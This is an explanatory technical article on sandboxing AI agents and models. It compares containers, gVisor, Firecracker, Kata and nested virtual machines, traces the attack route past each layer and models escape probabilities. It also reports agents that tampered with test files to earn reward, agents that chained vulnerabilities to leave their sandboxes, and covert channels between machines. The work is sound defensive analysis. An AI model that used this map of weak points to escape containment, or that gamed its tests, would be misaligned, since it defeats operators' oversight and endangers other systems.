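# Nested isolation layers for sandboxing AI systems, and what performance shortcuts do to them

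## What is being isolated, and which boundaries exist

Sandboxing means running a program so that it can affect only a limited part of the computer and network around it. Operators have long sandboxed browsers, mail servers and rented cloud machines. They now sandbox AI systems too, especially agents, which are AI models that act over many steps through tools such as a command line. A sandbox usually has several isolation layers, each a boundary that confined code must get through to reach what lies beyond it. An escape happens when confined code gains access beyond a boundary meant to contain it. Layers take time and memory, so designers use shortcuts, which are design choices that skip or reduce a layer to gain speed. How much protection remains depends on what the affected layer was doing.

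### Two things called sandboxing an AI

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes confining the process that runs the model itself. It describes a model service that splits its work between ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics processors (GPUs). The GPUs do most of the arithmetic that turns a prompt into an output. The CPUs distribute requests, move data between main memory and GPU memory, manage caches of intermediate results and control the model's access to databases and other outside services. Sandboxing the model in this sense means enclosing all of that machinery, including the weights, which are the numbers that training produced.

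Sandboxing an agent usually means confining the environment in which its commands run. The model emits text such as "run the tests", and a program called a harness executes that text as a command, often on another machine, and returns the result. The model's weights never enter the environment. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)*, by Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), describes this arrangement at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Training code runs on trusted GPU servers, model-written commands run in sandboxes elsewhere, and one gateway service is the only permitted network path between the two. Designers differ on where to put the harness. Amazon's sandbox service, described in *Sandman* by Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), keeps it outside the sandbox. The training system for coding agents described in *LEGO-RL* (2026) puts it inside, so calls to the model must leave the sandbox and the network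 boundary needs an opening for them.

Neither kind of confinement replaces the other. An agent that breaks out of its command environment may reach a machine that holds no weights, and an isolated inference server gives little protection if its output controls an unrestricted shell elsewhere. The engineering for sandboxing agents is also much further along. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) tabulates more than twenty agent sandboxes, whereas Mickens and colleagues believed their paper was the first to work out in detail how to confine a model at the level of computer systems.

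### A file read and a network packet

Suppose an agent's script reads a file on an ordinary computer with no sandbox. The processor has at least two privilege modes. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where the hardware blocks instructions that would reconfigure memory or drive a device. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs in kernel mode, where the hardware permits those instructions. The script can do arithmetic in user mode, but it cannot operate the disk, so it must request the file from the kernel through a system call. It puts a number identifying the request, and the request's arguments, into processor registers. It then executes a special instruction that switches the processor to kernel mode and jumps to an address the kernel set in advance. The kernel checks whether the program may read the file, copies the data into the program's memory and returns to user mode.

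Memory needs separate protection because programs read and write it with ordinary instructions, without making a system call. Every address the script uses is virtual. The processor translates it into a physical address using page tables, which map memory in small blocks (typically 4 kilobytes) and record whether the program may read, write or execute each one. Only the kernel can change these tables. Unless two programs share memory on purpose, neither has an address that maps to the other's data.

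If the file is not in memory yet, the kernel instructs the disk controller which blocks to fetch and where to put them. The controller then writes to memory by itself, a technique called direct memory access, and signals the processor when it has finished. The processor's page tables do not restrict that transfer, so without other protection a faulty or subverted device could overwrite anything in memory, including the kernel. The IOMMU prevents this by using its own translation tables to limit which memory a device can read and write.

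A network packet starts out the same way. The script makes a system call, and the kernel adds addresses, applies any firewall rules and leaves the packet in memory. The network card then reads it by direct memory access and sends it. After that, no page table or privilege mode affects what the packet does at its destination, so a sandbox can keep every file on the host safe and still let an agent attack another company's server. Reflection, which develops the open model Beam, enforces network policy separately from how it isolates running code. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives harm to external systems as one reason.

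Because of this separation, the network layer can be missing while everything else works. Yan and colleagues checked six sandboxes labeled as having no outbound access, and all six reached the internet, because only a patched version of the software installed the rules that enforce the label. The service now rejects the label unless it also installs the rules.

*Isolation*, a lecture in Stanford's computer security course, explains that an application must make system calls to damage the host, so a monitor that checks those calls can block the harmful ones. Every request must go through the monitor, and the confined program must be unable to tamper with the monitor. Performance shortcuts often let requests bypass it.

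An exception to the rule is that programs on the same processor share caches and execution units, so information can leak through timing or other shared hardware state instead of an intended interface. Such a leak is called a side channel, or usually a covert channel when both ends cooperate. The Stanford lecture gives an example of a covert channel between two virtual machines on the same hardware. At one in the morning, malware in one machine either runs a heavy calculation or does nothing. A listener in the other machine times its own calculation to read one bit, and neither program has to request access to the other from the kernel.

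### What remains in reach

A container is a group of processes with a restricted view of the system. The kernel gives them their own file tree, process list and network interfaces, and limits their memory and processor time. On Linux, a filter called seccomp can also reject system calls that the workload does not need. A file read still goes to the same kernel as it would without a container. All the containers share this host kernel, the kernel of the machine on which the sandboxes run.

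The attack surface is all the code and hardware that confined code can send input to, and the trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the isolation to hold. In a container, the host kernel belongs to both. Confined code can make any system call that the filter allows, or several hundred if there is no filter. One exploitable bug in the kernel code behind any of these calls can let an attacker run code in kernel mode and take control of the other containers.

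A virtual machine puts a second kernel between the sandboxed program and the host. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines and uses hardware support to keep them apart, gives each one its own guest kernel. When a program inside the virtual machine reads a file, the request goes to that guest kernel. Memory addresses are translated twice. The guest's page tables translate the program's address into what the guest kernel treats as a physical address, and a second set of tables, which the hypervisor controls, maps that to real memory.

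The guest kernel usually uses a virtual disk supplied by a virtual machine monitor, a host program such as QEMU or Firecracker that sets up one virtual machine and emulates its devices. When the guest kernel signals this disk, the processor stops running guest code, saves its state and switches to the hypervisor. This switch, called a VM exit, takes time. The hypervisor passes the request to the monitor, which reads the data from a file on the host with an ordinary system call, and the guest resumes. An outgoing packet takes a similar path through a virtual network card.

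Code in a virtual machine can still send input to the hypervisor, the emulated devices and any hardware it shares with other virtual machines. It can also attack the guest kernel, but that only gives it control of the virtual machine it already runs in. The Stanford lecture's "hypervisor security assumption" is that malware may infect the guest's operating system but cannot leave the virtual machine. This requires a hypervisor without exploitable bugs, and the argument for believing it is that some hypervisors are much simpler than a full operating system.

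Several designs move this boundary. A microVM is a virtual machine that emulates few devices, which helps it start quickly and use little memory and also reduces its attack surface. A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that answers a sandbox's system calls so that few reach the host kernel, and gVisor is the main example. Passthrough gives a sandbox direct access to a physical device such as a GPU. This removes the emulation and most of the exits, but it exposes real hardware to the confined code, and the IOMMU has to stop that hardware from accessing memory outside the sandbox.

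### What the boundary has to withstand

The mildest threat is faulty code. Huang and colleagues write that agents may corrupt filesystems, exhaust resources or interfere with system components. A container with a memory cap and a private copy of the files contains most such accidents, because code that fails by accident isn't written to exploit kernel bugs.

Code that an outsider steers is harder to contain. The outsider may hide instructions in a web page that the agent reads (prompt injection), or publish malware under a package name that models tend to invent. The outsider often wants something already inside the sandbox, such as source code or passwords. Limits on outgoing traffic help prevent that theft, but a second kernel between the sandbox and the host does not. Prasakis therefore draws one boundary between the sandbox and the host, and another between the sandbox and everything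 else on the network. In designing his sandbox for coding agents on Macs, he assumes the agent is an adversary with full privileges inside it, whether an outsider corrupted the agent or the model went wrong by itself.

Mickens and colleagues assume a capable model that searches for a way out of its sandbox. They worry that it could study the sandbox to learn how to defeat it, which makes side channels matter that faulty code would never exploit. In 2025 they acknowledged that they could only speculate about the gravest harms. But training already gives agents a reason to attempt smaller evasions, because an agent rewarded for passing tests can also earn that reward by tampering with them. Yan and colleagues report an agent that used a test-configuration file to bypass the tests. Their trainer now excludes such files from the work it grades and does the grading in a separate container. By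 2026 the concern extended well beyond test files, and Prasakis cites the OpenAI agents that chained several vulnerabilities to leave their sandbox and break into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Production services do not all defend against the same adversary. At Amazon, model-written code runs with root (administrator) rights inside containers that share a kernel with other workloads and have no system-call filter. Yan and colleagues acknowledge this and claim no protection against a malicious neighbour. Part of their reason is practical, because giving each sandbox a microVM would require either whole physical servers or nested virtualization, which means running a hypervisor inside a virtual machine. The choice is defensible if the threat is faulty code, but it leaves the shared kernel as the main barrier between a model that looks for kernel bugs and the other workloads on the machine.

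### Where the pressure for speed comes from

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a test scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Attempts must not interfere with one another, so each needs its own environment. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) ran 128 environments in parallel on one machine for a single weight update, with 8 attempts at each of 16 tasks.

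Production runs are far larger. Amazon's service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. Demand came in bursts, with one group of runs averaging 1.8 new sandboxes a second and peaking at 132. At DeepSeek, one job may request up to 32,000 sandboxes, and one unit of about 160 machines serves roughly 3 million a day.

*LEGO-RL* reports that setup takes a small share of an attempt's time on average, but a few very slow starts can hold up a whole batch if training waits for all of it. Asynchronous training, which continues with whatever has finished, hides part of the delay. Yan and colleagues point out that, even then, a waiting attempt occupies a slot that another could use.

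Memory is harder to share between sandboxes than processor time. In Amazon's traces, a sandbox spent 74 to 91 percent of its time waiting for the model to produce the next action. Other sandboxes can use the idle processor during that wait, but the waiting sandbox's files, installed packages and running programs have to stay where they are. With 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory per sandbox, one type of Amazon server has enough cores for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. DeepSeek fits up to 3,200 containers or up to 800 microVMs on a machine. These are production maximums for different workloads, not a controlled comparison, but the size of the gap helps explain why an operator would not put everything in a virtual machine.

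File access adds overhead because many tasks come with their own software image, a package of operating-system files, libraries and source code. A sandbox that downloads and unpacks its own copy repeats work that other sandboxes have already done. To reduce this overhead, Reflection exposes some image content from the host machine to the sandboxes as read-only files. DeepSeek loads image data only when a program requests it, which cut disk writes by 57 percent in its own test. Sharing image files between sandboxes avoids much of the repeated work, but it also gives confined code access to one more part of the system.

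GPU access is the most awkward of these problems, because some tasks have the agent write GPU code, and its speed can only be measured on a real GPU. DeepSeek lets several containers share one GPU or reserves it for one container at a time. The platform prepares the containers for these short tasks in advance and reuses them after a best-effort cleanup. Huang and colleagues rank this option as the least isolated of the four they offer.

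The choice of isolation boundary can depend on compatibility as well as speed. Reflection began with gVisor alone, then moved some tasks to Kata Containers, which run in microVMs, because those tasks needed more faithful Linux behaviour.

### Efficiency as part of the definition

The trade between isolation and speed is as old as the theory of virtual machines. In 1974 Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg set out what a control program, in present terms a hypervisor, must achieve before its product counts as a virtual machine:

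- **Equivalence:** a program behaves as it would on the bare machine, apart from differences in timing and in the amount of resources available.
- **Resource control:** a program cannot reach or alter any resource that the control program has not allocated to it.
- **Efficiency:** the great majority of instructions run directly on the processor, with no intervention by the control program.

The last condition deliberately excludes software interpreters, which imitate a processor instruction by instruction. An interpreter can be faithful and can inspect everything the confined program does, but it is too slow to meet this definition.

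Popek and Goldberg then asked which processors allow all three at once. They described the state of a machine as S = (E, M, P, R), where E is the contents of memory, M the privilege mode, P the position in the program and R a register that marks out the accessible stretch of memory. An instruction is a function from one state to another. It is *privileged* if it traps in user mode, meaning that it hands control to a fixed routine, but does not trap in kernel mode. It is *sensitive* if it can change the mode or the memory allocation, or if its result depends on the mode or on where in memory the program sits. All other instructions are innocuous. Their theorem gives a sufficient condition for building a virtual machine on a conventional computer of the time:

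sensitive instructions ⊆ privileged instructions

The proof works by constructing the control program, which runs in kernel mode while everything else, including the guest's own kernel, runs in user mode. Innocuous instructions run without intervention, which provides efficiency. Each sensitive instruction traps, and the control program carries out its effect on the virtual machine's own share of memory, which provides resource control. Engineers call this method trap-and-emulate, and the VM exit is its modern descendant. Intel's Pentium did not meet the condition, because more than a dozen of its sensitive instructions did not trap. Virtual machine software had to find and replace them while the guest ran, until Intel and AMD added hardware support in 2005 and 2006.

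Direct execution is in a sense the oldest shortcut, since most guest instructions run on the processor without software inspecting them first. It is safe as long as the hardware traps every sensitive instruction. Popek and Goldberg's theorem establishes this only for the processor and memory. Their formal model omits devices and interrupts, and their definition of equivalence exempts timing, so the proof covers neither device passthrough nor timing side channels.

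## How the layers are stacked in practice

When an agent's script reads a file, the components that handle the read depend on the sandbox. In a container, the host kernel handles almost all of it. gVisor puts a second, smaller kernel in front of the host kernel, while Firecracker and Kata Containers put a complete Linux kernel there, inside a virtual machine. Tracing the read shows which components take input from the sandbox, and so what an attacker has to defeat and in what order.

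### The hardened container

A container uses Linux namespaces to restrict what its processes can see and control groups to limit the resources they can use. Linux has eight kinds of namespace, including one for mounted filesystems and one for user identities. A hardened container adds a seccomp filter, which the kernel runs at every system call.

When the script opens a file, the seccomp filter runs first. It can check only the system call number and the values in the registers. The register for the file name holds the name's memory address, not the name itself, so the filter can block all file opens but can't block only certain files. The kernel then looks up the name in the container's mount namespace, where the file tree is usually a stack of read-only image layers with a writable layer on top, and checks permissions. If the data is in the page cache, which holds recently used file contents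 in memory, the kernel copies it from there. Otherwise the kernel's filesystem code and disk driver fetch it, and the control group counts the memory and disk traffic toward the container's usage. Everything on this route except the script is host kernel code.

Docker's default filter blocks only 40 to 50 of Linux's roughly 340 system calls, according to shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026). Stricter filters break programs. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trivial Linux program needs 15 calls, whereas a typical Ubuntu 15.04 installation needs 224, plus 52 variants of ioctl, a catch-all call for device-specific requests. An agent that may install any package is closer to the Ubuntu installation, so its operator has to leave most of the kernel open.

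An attacker needs only one exploitable bug in the kernel code that handles a permitted system call. Namespaces do not add a second barrier, because the same kernel implements them.

Adding a layer to a container can weaken it. Developers who want another process namespace inside a container often start the container in Docker's privileged mode, because setting up the inner process list requires an administrative right. According to shayon.dev, privileged mode also removes the seccomp filter, the limits on other administrative rights and the restrictions on devices, so the container loses most of its hardening.

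### gVisor

gVisor, which Google developed, replaces the program that normally launches containers with its own, called runsc. gVisor (2019) lists the other main parts. A platform intercepts the script's system calls. The Sentry, which is the user-space kernel, answers them. The Gofer, a separate process, serves files. In the stricter configuration, with an option called directfs turned off, a file read takes this route:

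1. The script makes a system call. Under the default platform, Systrap, a seccomp rule in the host kernel stops the call before it reaches the host's file code and diverts it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry looks up the path in its own record of mounted filesystems and finds that the file lies outside the sandbox.
3. The Sentry cannot open host files, so it sends a request to the Gofer over gVisor's *Filesystem* protocol, LISAFS.
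4. The Gofer opens the file and returns a file descriptor, which is a handle to a file that is already open.
5. The Sentry reads from the handle with a host system call of its own. A second seccomp filter, around the Sentry, checks that call, and the host kernel fetches the data.
6. The Sentry places the data in the script's memory, sets the registers as a kernel would, and lets the script continue.

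Many calls end at the second step. When a program asks for its own process number, the Sentry answers from its own process table and makes no host call. When a program waits for data from another program in the sandbox, the Sentry may use a host call to put a thread to sleep, but the program has no control over that call's arguments. gVisor's *Security Model* states that no system call passes straight through to the host. A sandboxed program therefore cannot use a kernel feature unless the Sentry's developers have written it in Go. According to shayon.dev, the Sentry implements around 200 calls and may make roughly 70 host calls.

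The filter around the Sentry also avoids the container filter's compatibility problem, because it has to allow only what the Sentry needs. That changes little whether the agent is building a compiler or running a web server.

An attacker who works through system calls must first take over the Sentry by exploiting a bug in its Go code, then exploit the host kernel using only the calls the second filter allows. gVisor's introduction for security researchers stresses that the Sentry and the host kernel share no code, so the same bug is unlikely to work against both. Go also prevents most of the memory errors that C permits, and the developers keep code that lacks this protection in specially named files to make it easier to audit.

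Some attacks do not follow this order. The sandboxed program runs directly on the processor, and the host kernel handles its traps before the Sentry does. A flaw in that handling, or in the processor, would let an attacker bypass the Sentry, so gVisor relies on the host and the platform to defend against such flaws. The host kernel also does more for a gVisor sandbox than for a virtual machine. A guest kernel usually keeps its own cache of file data, whereas the Sentry leaves much of this work to the host, which avoids duplicate copies in memory.

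gVisor has a second platform that uses KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, to intercept calls. Its documentation warns readers not to assume that virtualization hardware makes a system more secure by itself. gVisor emulates no devices in either mode, so the comparison with a virtual machine depends on whether device emulation or the Sentry's set of host calls is easier to attack.

### Firecracker

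Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Firecracker for Lambda, its service for running customers' short functions, and for its container service Fargate. Lambda at first used containers to separate each customer's functions from one another and virtual machines to separate customers. Agache and colleagues were dissatisfied with this because containers forced them to choose between security and compatibility, and because workloads packed badly into fixed-size virtual machines. They moved to microVMs, each with its own guest kernel and Firecracker process on the host.

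A file read in a microVM follows the same path as in other virtual machines, with KVM as the hypervisor and Firecracker as the monitor. If the data is in the guest's page cache, the read doesn't involve the host. Otherwise, the guest's disk driver puts a request in a queue in the guest's memory. Firecracker's disk emulation takes the request and reads the corresponding part of a backing file on the host. When the data is ready, KVM delivers an interrupt to the guest.

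A file request leaves the guest as a request for numbered disk blocks. File names, permissions and directory structure stay inside the guest kernel, so a sandboxed program cannot use an odd path or a rare filesystem feature to reach the host code that handles them. Because Agache and colleagues treat the guest kernel as untrusted from the outset, it can offer every Linux feature without changing the threat model, which a container filter cannot do.

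Firecracker's small size matters because its device emulation reads input the attacker wrote. The 2020 design emulates a disk, a network card and a serial console, and LWN also describes a keyboard controller with a single working key, which lets the guest request a reset. Firecracker has no BIOS, USB or graphics device. It had about 50,000 lines of Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, while QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines. Both also depend on about 120,000 lines of KVM. AWS states that Firecracker also lacks support for accelerators and hardware passthrough, so operators whose AI workloads need a GPU in the virtual machine use a larger monitor such as QEMU or Cloud Hypervisor.

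In production, a companion program called the jailer starts Firecracker. According to Firecracker's README, the jailer isolates the process with namespaces and control groups, then drops its administrative rights. Each type of thread in the process also has its own seccomp filter. Firecracker therefore runs inside something like a hardened container.

An attacker would probably start by taking over the guest kernel, which gives full control over what the virtual devices receive. The attacker could then exploit a bug in either Firecracker's device emulation or KVM. A device emulation bug puts the attacker inside the jailed process, where escape requires another flaw, such as a host kernel bug that the filter leaves reachable. A KVM bug puts the attacker directly in the host kernel, because KVM is part of it. An AWS architecture diagram (2019) shows a virtualization barrier and a jailer barrier,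 but only the device emulation route requires an attacker to cross both.

Firecracker also leaves scheduling, memory management and disk access to the host's Linux kernel. Agache and colleagues accept that this enlarges the trusted computing base. They defend the choice partly by citing earlier research, which found that only 3 percent of kernel bugs were in frequently used code paths. This supports their choice only to the extent that Firecracker keeps to those paths, and they base that claim on their own experience rather than a measurement.

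### Kata Containers and two sandboxes built for coding agents

Kata Containers keeps the ordinary container tools but runs the containers inside a virtual machine. Its runtime on the host starts the virtual machine using a monitor such as QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor or Firecracker. A small program inside the guest, the Kata agent, then creates the containers using the guest kernel's namespaces and control groups. In Kubernetes, the standard system for managing containers, each virtual machine usually holds one pod, a group of containers that belong together.

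A file read starts as it does in a hardened container, except that the guest kernel handles it. The next step depends on how Kata supplies the files. With virtio-fs, a common arrangement, the guest kernel sends file operations to a host process called virtiofsd, which carries them out on a host directory. This makes sharing files easy, but the host process has to handle names, links and attributes instead of block numbers. Firecracker does not offer virtio-fs, so with that monitor Kata has to give its guests block devices.

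To take over the host, an attacker in a Kata container must get past the restrictions inside the guest, take over the guest kernel, and then exploit a flaw in the monitor, KVM or the file-sharing process. If the flaw is outside KVM, the attacker must also escape any confinement the operator has put around the exploited process and then compromise the host kernel. Containers in the same pod share a guest kernel, so one can attack another without breaking out of the virtual machine.

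SideKernel, the sandbox Prasakis wrote for coding agents on Macs, uses Kata's guest kernel and a monitor written in Swift on top of Apple's Virtualization framework. When the agent reads a project file, the request goes from the guest kernel through VirtioFS to the real file on the Mac. The share is writable, so the agent can read, change or delete the entire project without escaping the sandbox. Prasakis accepts this risk because a coding agent has the same access without a sandbox. Access to files elsewhere on the Mac requires the user's approval in a dialog outside the virtual machine. A proxy on the host adds the login credentials to requests for the model, so the credentials stay out of the guest after the first login.

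*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) makes the opposite choice about files. In its design, each job runs in a Firecracker microVM with a copy of the project on a read-only disk, so file reads never touch the developer's own copy. The builder leaves credential files out of that disk. The agent's edits go to a separate writable disk and return to the host as a patch when the job ends. The host applies the patch only after a program called the signer has approved each file.

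Tracekit Box also has no network card. The guest can reach the host only through vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host, on three ports. One carries commands, another carries web traffic to a proxy, and the third supplies settings at startup. The proxy looks up internet addresses itself, so the guest makes no name lookups in which it could hide data. The signer approves each connection and keeps a signed record. The agent holds placeholders instead of real passwords, and the proxy inserts the real passwords only in requests to approved hosts.

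These controls limit what an agent can do without escaping, but the barrier against an escape is weaker than Firecracker's designers intended. Ghosh's first version runs Firecracker without the jailer, so an attacker who takes over the monitor is still restricted by its seccomp filter but not by the namespaces the jailer would add. All 13 of Ghosh's end-to-end checks passed, but they test whether the rules work as written, such as whether the proxy refuses a forbidden address, and not whether the system resists an attack on the monitor.

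### A virtual machine inside a virtual machine

Firecracker and Kata need the processor's virtualization features. A company that rents a cloud machine usually gets a virtual machine, where those features work only if the provider exposes them. The provider's hypervisor protects other customers from this tenant but doesn't isolate the tenant's sandboxes from each other. To put a hypervisor boundary around each sandbox, the tenant needs nested virtualization or a whole physical server. LWN reports that AWS used a whole physical server to demonstrate Firecracker with 4,000 microVMs. Amazon's training sandboxes, which Yan and colleagues describe, run in containers instead.

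Nested virtualization has three levels. L0 is the provider's hypervisor, which runs on the physical machine. L1 is the rented virtual machine, which runs the tenant's hypervisor. L2 is the sandbox, a virtual machine that L1 creates. On Intel processors the hardware supports only one level of hypervisor, so every exit, including those from L2, goes to L0. L0 has to run L1 as if L1 controlled the hardware.

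For each virtual machine, Intel's hardware keeps a control structure that holds the processor state to load and a list of events that should cause an exit.

1. L1 fills in a control structure for L2 and executes the instruction that starts a virtual machine. L1 is itself a guest, so the instruction causes an exit to L0.
2. L0 merges L1's structure with its own settings for L1. The merged version lets the processor run L2 directly, within the limits L0 has set for L1.
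3. L2 does something that causes an exit, such as signalling its virtual disk. The processor switches to L0.
4. L0 finds that the event is L1's to handle. It copies the details into L1's structure and resumes L1 at the point where L1 expects to deal with an exit.
5. L1's hypervisor reads the details, does its work, updates the structure and restarts L2. Without further help, each access to the structure causes another exit to L0, and so does the restart.

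If L1's handler contains *k* instructions that cause exits, including the one that restarts L2, one exit from L2 produces 1 + *k* exits to L0. Another level of nesting would increase the number further, because each of the *k* instructions in the new hypervisor would cause its own series of exits to L0.

In *The Turtles Project* (2010), Muli Ben-Yehuda and colleagues at IBM added nested virtualization for Intel processors to KVM. They made each exit faster to handle and reduced the number of exits. L0 copied only the parts of the control structure that had changed. They also modified L1 to read and write the structure with ordinary memory instructions, which cause no exits. Intel later built hardware support for much the same technique.

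The next problem was memory, because an address in L2 needs three translations and the hardware can perform only two. The program's address is translated to an L2 physical address, then to an L1 physical address, and then to a real one. Turtles combined the last two translations into one table, which L0 maintains. L2's kernel can then change its own page tables without causing an exit, which older methods required. Turtles also let L2 drive a physical network card directly, bypassing both hypervisors. This two-level passthrough depends on the IOMMU for its safety.

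The obvious route for an attacker in L2 is to break into L1 first, which gives them control of the tenant's machine and all its sandboxes. Reaching other customers then requires a second escape, from L1 to L0. The two barriers may not be independent, though. If both levels run KVM, one bug could allow both escapes. L0 also handles every exit from L2 before L1 does, so a flaw in L0's nesting code could let an attacker bypass L1.

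gVisor offers a way to add a layer without nesting. gVisor describes Systrap as well suited to running inside a virtual machine because it needs no virtualization hardware, and says that its KVM platform is generally slower than Systrap when nested. Perot and Chen (2026), in *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, set up three AI agents this way on a rented Google Cloud machine. One agent runs its code in Docker containers, which themselves run inside a gVisor sandbox. The inner Docker has every administrative right within that sandbox and none on the host. An attacker there who escapes from the container reaches the Sentry, and the Sentry, the tenant's Linux kernel and Google's hypervisor still stand between the attacker and other customers. A break-in to the tenant's kernel, however, exposes all three agents.

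### What sandbox services and coding agents use

Hosted services have mostly settled on different stacks from tools that run on developers' own machines. The table lists a few examples. The entries for Cursor, Codex CLI, Claude Code and Gemini CLI are as of February 2026.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Isolation | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2B, Vercel Sandbox | Provider's servers | Firecracker microVM | Prasakis |
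| Daytona | Provider's servers | Container or microVM | Prasakis |
| Docker Sandboxes | Developer's machine | MicroVM | Prasakis |
| Cursor | Developer's machine | Seatbelt on macOS; Landlock and seccomp on Linux | shayon.dev |
| Codex CLI | Developer's machine | Operating-system rules, with network access off by default | shayon.dev |
| Claude Code, Gemini CLI | Developer's machine | Operating-system rules, off by default | shayon.dev |

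Seatbelt and Landlock are features of the macOS and Linux kernels that restrict which files and other resources a program can use. Cursor uses them to let its agent write to the open project and to temporary files, while requiring it to ask before writing elsewhere or using the network. These rules cut interruptions by about 40 percent compared with requiring approval for every command. The agent still runs on the host kernel, but the rules keep it from mistakenly altering files outside the project.

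Many developers use none of these. In an informal survey by Prasakis, 26 of 68 users of coding agents were running a sandbox and 35 had never used one. A third of the respondents worked in security, so sandbox use may well be lower among developers in general.

### Policy or a second kernel

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) develops the operating-system approach furthest. Wang and Zheng argue that containers and microVMs suit long-running services better than they suit a coding agent, which may launch dozens of short commands a minute on a laptop where it has no administrator rights. Containers and microVMs require software images and privileges, and they add startup delays. They also don't by themselves determine what matters most on a developer's machine, such as whether a command may read a private key or which web address it may send data to.

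Sandlock starts each command as an ordinary process. Landlock and seccomp enforce the rules that are fixed in advance, such as which directories the command may read. When a decision depends on the particular system call, the kernel forwards the call to a supervisor, a process outside the sandbox. A file read under fixed rules goes directly to the host kernel, where Landlock checks the path and the normal file code reads the file. If the user wants to be able to undo the command's changes, the supervisor also handles opening the file. It looks for a changed copy first and uses the original if there isn't one.

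The supervisor can allow one type of request to one web address and refuse others to the same server, although for encrypted traffic the command must accept a certificate that lets the sandbox read its messages. A user can also divide a task into stages, so that one stage can read private data but has no network access, and the next can use the network but cannot open the private files. This limits the damage from prompt injection, though Wang and Zheng caution that a compromised stage can still influence the data it passes on.

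gVisor raises two objections to sandboxes that inspect system calls and then let them continue. A program with several threads can change an argument after the check but before the kernel uses it, and a permitted call can still reach a kernel bug. Wang and Zheng have a good answer to the first. For network calls, the supervisor copies the argument, checks the copy and makes the call itself. Before a program launch, it freezes every thread and process that could change the arguments. Landlock applies the path rules within the kernel, so there is no gap between a check on the name and its use.

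They do not answer the second objection, because they trust the host kernel and place its vulnerabilities outside their threat model. The gVisor project describes a workload confined only by kernel rules as "one system call away from host compromise". An attacker could also target the supervisor, which handles requests from the sandbox but runs outside it. A serious bug there could expose the developer's account even if the kernel is sound. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks of allowed and forbidden actions, and all matched the policy, but none attacked the kernel or the supervisor.

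Wang and Zheng write that for hostile code from several customers "a microVM remains the right answer". Their case is strongest for an agent that makes mistakes or follows planted instructions, since most of the harm it can do requires no kernel bug. Their case is much weaker for a model that can find and exploit such bugs, because no other barrier remains after one successful exploit. An operator who faces both threats can combine the two approaches. Tracekit Box already places detailed rules for network traffic and passwords outside a microVM, and Sandlock could enforce file rules inside one. On a Mac, Sandlock would have to run in a virtual machine anyway, because Landlock exists only on Linux.

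## What stacked layers guarantee in theory, and the Guillotine design

Two sandboxes together protect better than the stronger one alone only if an attacker has to defeat both. Real stacks are often weaker than you would estimate by multiplying the probabilities of an attacker defeating each layer.

### Multiplying the layers

Suppose confined code must get through three layers in order. Let p₁ be the chance that it defeats the first, p₂ the chance that it defeats the second once it is through the first, and p₃ the chance that it defeats the third once it is through both. The chance of a full escape is the product:

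P(escape) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃

Assumed values of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.02 multiply to 0.00005, or one in 20,000. These numbers illustrate the model and do not describe any actual product.

Now let a designer open a direct path for speed, such as access to a physical device. Assume that it leads past all three layers and fails with a chance of 0.01, independently of the layers. Code escapes if either route fails:

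P(escape) = 1 − (1 − 0.00005) × (1 − 0.01) ≈ 0.01005

That is about 200 times the original figure, and the strength of the three layers now has almost no effect on it. Halving every layer's chance of failure would lower the total only from 0.01005 to 0.01001, while halving the direct path's chance would roughly halve the total. A shortcut that skipped only the first layer would do less damage, because code would still have to defeat the other two. The chance would be 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 20 times the original.

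The case for adding a layer under the operating system is about as old as commercial virtual machines. *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity* (Donovan and Madnick, 1975) compared a conventional two-level system with IBM's VM/370, which had three levels and could take more. A hypervisor can be expected to isolate better than an operating system mainly because it can be much smaller and simpler, as Karger and Safford explain in *Security and Performance Trade-Offs in I/O Operations for Virtual Machine Monitors*. In the model, this gives the hypervisor's layer a low chance of failure. A hypervisor that gains devices and features loses some of this advantage, even though the number of layers stays the same.

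### Failures that layers share

The formula is sound, but it is easy to use the wrong value for p₂, which is the chance that the second layer fails *after the first has failed*. This can be far higher than the second layer's failure rate on its own.

If a nested virtual machine runs KVM at both levels, for instance, one bug may defeat both. If it always does, p₂ is 1, and the chance of escape in the example rises from 0.00005 to 0.05 × 1 × 0.02 = 0.001. Safety engineers call a single fault that defeats several safeguards a common-cause failure. gVisor reduces this risk because its user-space kernel shares no code with the host kernel, though both still run on the same processor.

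Every layer on a machine relies on the processor to keep memory and privilege modes apart. Let c be the chance that one processor flaw opens the whole stack:

P(escape) = c + (1 − c) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃

If c is 0.001, the total is about 0.00105, and nearly all of it comes from the processor. A fourth layer that failed one time in 20 would lower the total by less than 5 percent, because it would depend on the same processor as the other three.

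Credentials can connect layers that share no code. If a sandbox contains a password that also works on the machine managing the sandbox, anyone who reads the password can log in to that machine without attacking a kernel.

Repeated attempts also make an escape more likely. If each attempt had an independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one escape in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 0.00005, that chance would reach 63 percent after 20,000 attempts. DeepSeek starts about three million sandboxes a day on one unit of its platform. If each held an agent that tried once to escape, about 150 would escape each day at the same p.

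Software doesn't fail like that, because every sandbox runs the same code. A flaw in one is in all of them, and an attack that works once will usually work again until someone fixes the flaw. The 0.00005 is better read as the chance that this version of the stack contains a chain of flaws that the attacker can find. In the extreme case, where one attacker's success opens every copy, the average over three million sandboxes is still 150 escapes, but almost every version would have none and a very rare one would have three million. A long record without escapes is therefore weaker evidence of security than the number of attempts suggests, particularly if a more capable model arrives the next day.

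Patching changes the odds of escape but doesn't make escape attempts independent. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which an AI agent escaped from a virtual machine three times, finding different flaws after each round of updates.

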